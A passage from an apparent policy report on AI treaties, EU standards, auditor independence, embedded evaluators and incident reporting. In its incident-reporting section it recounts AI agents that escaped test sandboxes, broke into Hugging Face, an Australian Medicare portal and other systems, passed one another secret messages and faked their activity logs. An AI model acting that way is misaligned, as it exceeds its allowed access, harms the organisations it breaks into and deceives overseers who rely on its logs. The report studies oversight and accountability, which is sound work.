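For that reason, the cruder method of limiting communication between chips looks attractive. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but allow each group only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. The data centre could still serve customers but would be of little use for a large training run, and nobody would have to see its code. Developers might still find ways to train over low-bandwidth connections, so Scher's draft would ban research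 on that too.

Another problem is that Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, while enforcing the treaty would require detecting a few dozen. Martin and Kelly's claim is therefore easiest to defend for a limit on very large projects.

### How an agreement should end

Governments will be reluctant to accept a limit if they can't see how it would end. Finke (2026) examined earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, and found none that set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with what happens if one country wants to leave early.

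Finke judges possible conditions by four standards, in this order of importance:

1. whether the condition tracks the real risk
2. whether countries keep enough freedom of action
3. whether everyone can tell when somebody has met it
4. whether it has worked in earlier treaties

No simple condition does well on all of them. Everyone can check a fixed date, but the date doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and developers may spend the last year preparing to speed up as soon as it passes. A council of experts could track the risk more closely, but a government worried about unemployment might disagree with experts who were thinking mainly about extinction, and it would resent being overruled.

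Finke recommends a limit that lasts for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. Scher and colleagues suggest some possible conditions, such as a scientific consensus on how to align superintelligence and a track record of several years in solving alignment problems.

Postponing the conditions makes a treaty easier to sign, and the organisation will know more in five years than negotiators know now. But countries would sign without knowing what they will have to show, and the organisation's staff may be slow to decide that their work is no longer needed.

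Under Finke's plan, a country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty started to build one. Four months is short for an international agreement, though longer than the three months in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country that wanted to cheat could prepare secretly and give notice when it was nearly ready, which would leave its rivals much less than four months to respond.

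### What the nuclear and chemical treaties teach

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) includes it among five security agreements with lessons for AI, because it promotes peaceful nuclear energy while inspecting facilities to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. According to Scher and colleagues, it monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Governments have let foreigners monitor some of their most sensitive sites for decades, so they could plausibly accept cameras in data centres.

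The think tank CNAS (2024) attributes the system's success to control of weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. They are expensive, few factories can make them, and a large training run needs thousands.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails once training is over. Unlike plutonium, a model's weights can be copied, and a thief can do it in minutes. Some developers also publish their weights. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes this objection and adds that AI has uses in almost every industry. This is a strong argument against treating every model like a bomb, but a weaker one against a cap on new training, because the cap applies before there are weights to copy.

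Failures like the treaty's would also be harder to tolerate in an AI agreement. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the treaty and acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The world has lived with these four additional nuclear powers, and most people still count the treaty as a success. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, the world could not accept even one such exception to an AI agreement.

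Chemical weapons offer a better precedent for inspecting private companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states, and its inspectors visit civilian chemical plants as well as military sites. Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes* contrasts these inspectors, who answer to governments, with AI companies' safety staff, who do similar work but answer to a chief executive. Chemical companies also have trade secrets, and they have come to tolerate inspections.

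Challenge inspections in the chemical treaty are also better designed than those in Scher's draft. They go ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's council votes to stop them, so a suspected country can't block one alone. But no member seems ever to have requested one, perhaps because a wrong accusation would be embarrassing.

Inspections can still miss small violations. In 2017, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons stockpile. The following year, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union, and Britain blamed Russia. Inspectors had checked what Russia declared, but it may have kept an undeclared supply, and a poisoning requires very little nerve agent. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if small clusters became enough to train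 a dangerous model.

Countries' incentives to accept limits may matter more than inspections. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Countries that gave up nerve gas still had bombs and missiles. CNAS (2022) reports a similar finding from the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, that weapons are difficult to ban when they are the only means to some end. Advanced AI may have no substitute, and it also makes money. Supporters of a treaty can answer that a country doesn't need a substitute for a weapon it can't control, but that argument is persuasive only to governments that already believe they could lose control of AI.

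### Secrecy, power and lost benefits

Inspections could reveal the secrets that developers most want to keep. Under Scher's draft, inspectors would see all the code and data for any training run above 10²² operations. They would work under supervision and couldn't take data away, but they could still remember ideas they saw. The technical body would also pass everything it learned to the United States and China, so a French or Korean company would have to show its methods to the governments of its two strongest competitors. Military data centres raise the same problem, and the draft allows less intrusive checks there, so they would be the obvious place to cheat.

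A more serious objection is that the draft could concentrate power. It allows for chips that the council could switch off remotely, so two governments acting together might disable data centres anywhere. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralise information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The draft does require American and Chinese agreement, which protects each country from the other but gives much less protection to everyone else, including American and Chinese researchers whose own governments would be monitoring them.

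Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold more power than anyone in history. That is a good answer if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, the treaty would create the surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen.

People would also lose the benefits of better AI, perhaps for decades. They could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems for medicine or science. But the restrictions would also cover advances in making AI chips, which could affect smartphones too, because factories use some of the same processes for both kinds of chip. Poorer countries might ask for a share of existing AI's benefits in exchange for joining. *Treaty-Following AI* identifies enforcing such promises over time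 as a separate hurdle, since the countries with the best AI could stop sharing once everyone else had given up developing it.

Some sceptics would prefer a single international project. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* calls this an "International Monopoly", an approach that many scholars and policymakers favoured for nuclear technology in the 1940s. Inspectors would have less to watch if only one project could legally build advanced AI. But countries would have to give up more sovereignty, and whoever ran the project would have the concentrated power that the sceptics fear.

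### Where the talks stand

No government is negotiating a treaty like Scher's. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 members and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's yearly report must avoid prescribing policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. Neither body can set limits or send inspectors. The panel could still help by giving governments a shared account of the risks, which might persuade more of them that winning a race is worse than having no race.

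The UN is also choosing a new secretary-general. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as critical because António Guterres, who repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control, is leaving after a decade in office.

The United States and China have made a little more progress. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Shortly before Trump met Xi in September 2026, two participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts published further proposals. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that these included a ban on autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems, a common definition of "meaningful human control" and a hotline for incidents.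 Neither government publicly endorsed them.

At their summit on 24 September, the US and China agreed on an AI hotline. Lee Jae-min, a law professor in Seoul, considers this noteworthy for a meeting that critics called largely ceremonial, and thinks emergency measures may be the least that rivals can agree on (Lee, in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*). If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, an early call might prevent retaliation, but only if someone answered. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times, doubts the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says Chinese officers wait for instructions from the top, which may take days.

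The governments also announced regular talks. The United States calls them a "super intelligence" dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while China's statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. As of early December, neither government appears to have published any result from one, and nothing announced so far includes a limit on training or a right to inspect. Trump still opposes broad restraints, and Beijing suspects that American controls on technology are meant to preserve American dominance.

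Other countries could try to move first. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to admit AI products to their markets only if the developers accept testing and independent audits. LaForge and Orr want these countries to agree on red lines in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders have also endorsed a call for an international AI agency. Companies would find it expensive to lose so many customers at once. But a condition on sales, like the EU's AI Act, wouldn't reach a model that its developer used only in its home country.

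## Who writes the technical standards and who audits the companies

If India or Japan made independent audits a condition of selling AI there, as LaForge and Orr propose, somebody would have to tell the auditors what to check. Statutes are seldom that detailed. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but even an honest developer couldn't tell from those words which tests to run or which results should stop a release. Whoever turns the words into specific instructions has a lot of influence over where the limit is set.

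### From Article 55 to the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains the instructions for general-purpose models. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts responsible for the safety chapter say that the work took nine months and that they have backgrounds in industry, academia and policymaking. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 participants contributed.

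Civil society groups could comment on each draft and attend meetings, but they didn't have the same access as the companies. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that model developers got their own workshops with the drafters. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, acknowledged the industry's role. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs," she said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. She was trying to persuade companies to sign, so she may have exaggerated how well it suited them.

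The safety chapter breaks the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk into steps:

1. The developer identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. It tests the model for each risk, trying as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would.
3. It compares the results with risk levels that it defined beforehand, leaving a margin of safety.
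4. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards or doesn't proceed.
5. It explains its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

An official can check whether a developer took each step. Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous if it doubles a novice's chance of completing a difficult laboratory procedure. The official can ask for the date of that decision, the test results and the size of the margin. But if another developer chooses a fivefold increase instead, the official can't use the Code to show that this threshold is wrong, because the Code doesn't set a figure to compare it with.

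Earlier versions of the code contained key performance indicators, which measure how well a developer carries out each commitment. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced them with stronger reporting duties, and its introduction warned readers not to expect them back. That draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, while the final chapter has ten. Fixed numbers would have gone out of date quickly, as Fauchet expects of any AI standard, but without them the AI Office has to argue about each developer's judgement separately.

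CSIS notes that the act doesn't require third-party evaluations. The Code does, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception may matter for years, because there are few qualified evaluators.

By September 2026, 21 organisations had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which refused to sign in 2025, isn't on the list, and neither are the leading Chinese developers.

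Signing the Code doesn't change what the law requires. Signatories can show that they comply with the act by following the Code, while other developers must show it "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Meta, which didn't sign, has to persuade officials that its own method is good enough.

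### The slower route through European standards

The EU planned to use formal standards to spell out its rules for high-risk AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025. A joint committee of experts drafts each standard, national standards bodies collect public comments and vote, and the Commission decides whether to recognise the result. A company that follows a recognised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that an authority that thinks the company broke the law has to prove it. Following the Code of Practice doesn't give a company this presumption.

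The committee missed its deadline. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, and companies complained that they would have to comply without knowing how. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The amending law, which took effect in July 2026, postponed most of the duties to 2 December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

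A technical committee's slowness therefore helped postpone a law that elected politicians had passed. Nothing suggests that the committee's members stalled on purpose, but many of them worked for companies that gained from the delay. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members in early 2025 and found that more than half came from companies or consultancies and roughly one in ten from civil society. Legislators could guard against such delays by preparing a simpler fallback rule that applies if the standards are late. The AI Act already lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" in some such cases, but the EU chose to postpone the law's deadlines instead.

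### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor checks a company's conduct against a written rule. When the company chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

There is good evidence from the Indian state of Gujarat of how much an auditor's independence can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

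Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%, so the auditors missed nearly nine out of ten violations. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

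The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. A second person can also repeat a chimney reading, while two good evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether an AI deceived them, which makes a lenient AI auditor harder to catch. But knowing who would hire them next was enough to make the Gujarat auditors lenient, even without a contract that tied their fee to a good result.

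California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for AI auditors, which the law calls "independent verification organizations" (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The law doesn't require any developer to hire one. A developer that does may pay the organisation reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the developer can't manage the organisation or control its conclusions.

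Under an early draft of SB 813, if a certified model injured somebody, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That gave developers a strong reason to seek certification. The final law makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence. This protects injured people when a developer has bought a certificate from a lenient auditor, but it also gives developers less to gain from an audit.

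A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, they must join a public register before selling audits of compliance with state AI law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that auditors can't check their own work, assign someone who worked on the same matter for the company in the past year, or negotiate for a job there during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. Without that rule, an auditor can write a favorable report and apply for a job at the company days later.

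Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, while New York and California only ask developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. New York's bill once required outside evaluations, but it met fierce opposition, and California's SB 53 gained a similar requirement in July 2025 and lost it before the final vote, CSIS reports.

The Illinois audits will test developers largely against frameworks the developers wrote themselves. If a developer promises "regular" tests for hacking ability, an auditor can confirm that the tests took place even if they were too easy. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, makes this criticism of OpenAI's proposal for similar federal audits, and adds that those audits wouldn't check whether the company had redacted too much from its public report. She also points out that the certified assessors the plan relies on don't exist yet.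 Because there are only about five frontier developers, she thinks government assessors might be quicker to set up and more independent.

A state that keeps private auditors could still copy Gujarat's approach. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the state could assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests. If an auditor falsified five results, the second team would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of repeating at least one of those tests. But random assignment requires enough auditors to choose from, and the same few groups now appear in nearly every AI company's announcements.

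### What embedded evaluators can see

Most audits cover records or a finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September, Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Altman responded with the same promise.

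By early December, the two companies had made these arrangements:

| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Anthropic's risk assessments and safety practices | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic | Faculty, owned by Accenture | Model tests and attempts to break safeguards | More limited rights than METR's |
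| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Public report after redactions |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Public report after redactions |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Public report after redactions |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

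METR's access at Anthropic is the closest to an employee's. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture.

OpenAI offers less, because its assessors can use their access only for agreed questions. Apollo may talk only to staff OpenAI approved, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, says Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces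 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

These restrictions matter because evaluators often don't know what to ask for. An engineer might mention over lunch that the monitoring software keeps crashing, but probably won't if they need permission to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, two of whom believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, but whichever account is right, the dismissals give the remaining staff a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

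Thezvi thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors and deserves credit for inviting them voluntarily, but he concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The contracts are short, with Transluce staying for only six weeks, which makes OpenAI's reply plausible but also lets it end the experiment quietly.

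Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies are another weakness. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

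Non-profits have subtler ties. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI gave it for free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The investigation also used a model from the same family as the models that carried out the attack. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. But few people understand frontier models, and excluding everyone with friends at a developer could leave hardly anyone competent to do the work.

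### What they may publish, and who acts on it

The right to publish was the hardest part to negotiate. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic says this doesn't describe all its talks, and OpenAI says it didn't seek approval over full reports.

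The companies reasonably worry that an evaluator could take a training method to a competitor. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, if Apollo found that OpenAI's monitor missed 30% of attempts at subversion because of how a new training method works, OpenAI could accept the figure but redact the explanation. Readers then couldn't judge whether the next model would have the same flaw.

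Two safeguards make such redactions easier to detect. METR can publicly challenge a redaction at Anthropic without revealing what was redacted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unflattering.

METR reports that in October one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. These results from such a small effort suggest that giving outside researchers more access would be worthwhile.

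However, nobody has to act on what the evaluators find. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for an authority that can restrict the bank's business. METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic could end its access. Amodei has since proposed making embedded evaluators compulsory, which would remove that weakness if Congress agreed.

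California's registered auditors have a similar problem. AB 1405 requires them to give their report, including any gaps in their access, to the company they audited, but not to the state or the public. The state can remove a bad auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. But a developer that gets a critical report from a competent auditor can keep it private and do nothing about it. Legislators could fix this fairly easily by requiring auditors to send serious findings to a regulator with the power to demand changes.

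### What say the public has

The public can comment on these rules more easily than it can help decide them. SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the agency only has to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate". People can comment on draft European standards through their national standards body, but the drafts are technical and few citizens know they exist. Khan notes that OpenAI's federal plan leaves out the public consultation that American agencies normally hold before they change binding rules. She thinks such consultation helps keep the regulated companies from capturing the regulator.

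A citizens' assembly tries to avoid hearing only from people who choose to turn up. Organisers draw a cross-section of the population by lot, pay people for their time and let them question experts before they vote. Assemblies are much better suited to questions of value, on which engineers have no special authority, than to technical choices such as where to set a perplexity limit. An assembly could consider, for example, how much risk of disaster is worth accepting for faster medical research.

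In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran one of the best-documented public consultations on AI. It took place online, with less discussion than an assembly would have. They asked about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed rules and voted on other people's, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team turned the statements with broad support into principles and trained a model on them. About half of the ideas matched Anthropic's own principles. The model was as capable as one trained on Anthropic's principles and showed less social bias.

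When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the public consultation, on respect for disability rights. It didn't adopt the full set for its products. The consultation shows that ordinary people can write rules that developers can use, but Anthropic chose the question and decided what to do with the answers. It asked how a chatbot should behave, not whether anyone should build a more powerful one. A government that wanted the public's help with that second question could promise beforehand to publish a reply to each recommendation, with reasons for any it rejected.

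## How a breach becomes known: incident reports and whistleblowers

People can object to a breach only if they hear about it. During 2026, AI agents from several developers got into other organisations' computers without permission. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the best-known break-in by its agents until the victim described the attack publicly.

### Who found the incidents of 2026

| Incident | Event | Developer found out | Developer told the victim | Public found out | Who brought it to light |
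|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Between 16 and 20 July | About 20 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI told the government, which told the public |
| OpenAI agents in RubyGems, a software repository | Unclear | After outsiders found it | Unclear | Unclear | The Nightingale Collective |
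| OpenAI agents in a dormant German wiki | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Anthropic models in three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google model in three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | By September | Unclear |
| Meta models in outside organisations | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By September | Meta |

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and shut it down on its own, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, without saying whose. Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI realised only after that announcement that the agent was its own. OpenAI said the investigation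 contained several inaccuracies but didn't identify them. If Reuters is right, the public knows about the attack largely because Hugging Face chose to disclose it, which a company more afraid of embarrassment might not have done.

Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team noticed in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, that models under test had reached the open internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed some warnings and didn't act on others. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed much of this itself in a 37-page report on 26 August.

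METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. OpenAI had asked for it and set its scope, and the researchers agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had responded. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the analysis covered 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, says it began with 26 June. Either way, it left out May, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI to learn what the company knew that month.

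Outsiders have since filled in some of the gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Bielefeld, Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and were probing the site as early as 13 May. Two other experts agreed that the agents were OpenAI's, though nobody found evidence that this probing led to a breach. OpenAI says it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers think the activity went beyond what the company disclosed. In the RubyGems case, two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's staff learned that their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, a safety group, had found the activity. Such investigations depend on agents leaving traces in public places, so outsiders may find no sign of a break-in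 on a private network.

The cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta are harder to reconstruct. Press coverage mostly leaves out when these companies discovered the break-ins and when they told the victims, so it is hard to say whether they acted faster than OpenAI. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The May date for the Google case deserves some caution because it comes from a brief report on a Ukrainian local news site, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. Mission Local reports that Meta publicised incidents too.

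### Ninety-seven days in the Medicare case

The Medicare case has the fullest timeline, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs events from them. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

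OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. It told Services Australia 29 days after that, in an email sent at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email, and the public learned of it 14 days after the email was sent.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the agent, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes his deputy, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor". The portal was an old system that held aggregated statistics. But OpenAI and the government would have needed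 to respond much faster if the agent had reached hospital records, and neither had a tested way to do so.

### What developers must report

California, New York and the EU all require developers to report certain incidents to officials. KQED points out that no law requires developers to tell the public about these incidents, although California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches.

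| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days after the developer becomes aware, depending on severity |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
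| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Yearly anonymised totals from 2027 | Yearly anonymised totals from 2028 | No automatic publication |

In California, the duty covers "critical safety incidents". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) recognises four kinds:

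1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
2. one of the catastrophic risks that the law defines causes harm
3. a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk

The first three depend on harm that has already happened. A thief could copy the weights of the world's most capable model without triggering the reporting duty, as long as nobody got hurt. The bill was once broader. In a California State Senate press release, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, said it would require reports of major cyberattacks and loss of control. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, later changes confined some categories to incidents that result in harm.

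Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the Anthropic, Meta or German cases either. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold.

The fourth category is less clear. According to KQED, the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. But the statute excludes only deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. METR's report, published 16 days after Snow gave his opinion, says that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. OpenAI could reply that this didn't demonstrate a greater risk of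 catastrophe, and the state would have to decide who was right.

If the state sticks to Snow's view and developers reported nothing else, California's first yearly report could show no incidents at all for 2026.

New York's law appears to use much the same definition, so it would probably have missed the same cases. The version the legislature passed in 2025 was broader. The New York State Senate text counted a frontier model's autonomous misbehaviour as a safety incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The National Law Review lists critical failures of a developer's controls as another trigger. The Hugging Face attack would have had a good chance of qualifying under either. The new office might be able to restore some of the broader definition's coverage. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the office may impose additional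 reporting or publication requirements.

The EU's reporting duty is broader. Under the AI Act, serious incidents include serious harm to people's health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. CSIS notes that the Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines by severity. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm.

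OpenAI signed the Code, so the five-day deadline could plausibly have applied to the Hugging Face attack. However, an unreleased model carried out most of the attack, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the act's exclusion for research and testing covers the whole test. The Commission could reply that breaking into a real company isn't research. Officials would normally keep a report confidential, so the public may never learn whether OpenAI filed one. The German wiki was on European territory, but hijacking a dormant website may not be serious enough to require a report. The case for requiring one is even weaker for an Australian portal.

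### Deadlines that start too late

Every one of these deadlines starts when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report one. If California's 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. New York's 72-hour limit would have moved the deadline to 15 August. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days that passed before OpenAI recorded the break-in. The company found it only because it went back over billions of old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack.

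The report would also have gone to officials in California or New York, and neither state's law appears to require a developer to warn an organisation that its model has broken into. The Australian government might therefore have waited just as long. A better rule would set one deadline for telling officials and a shorter one for telling the victim, who may need to change passwords immediately.

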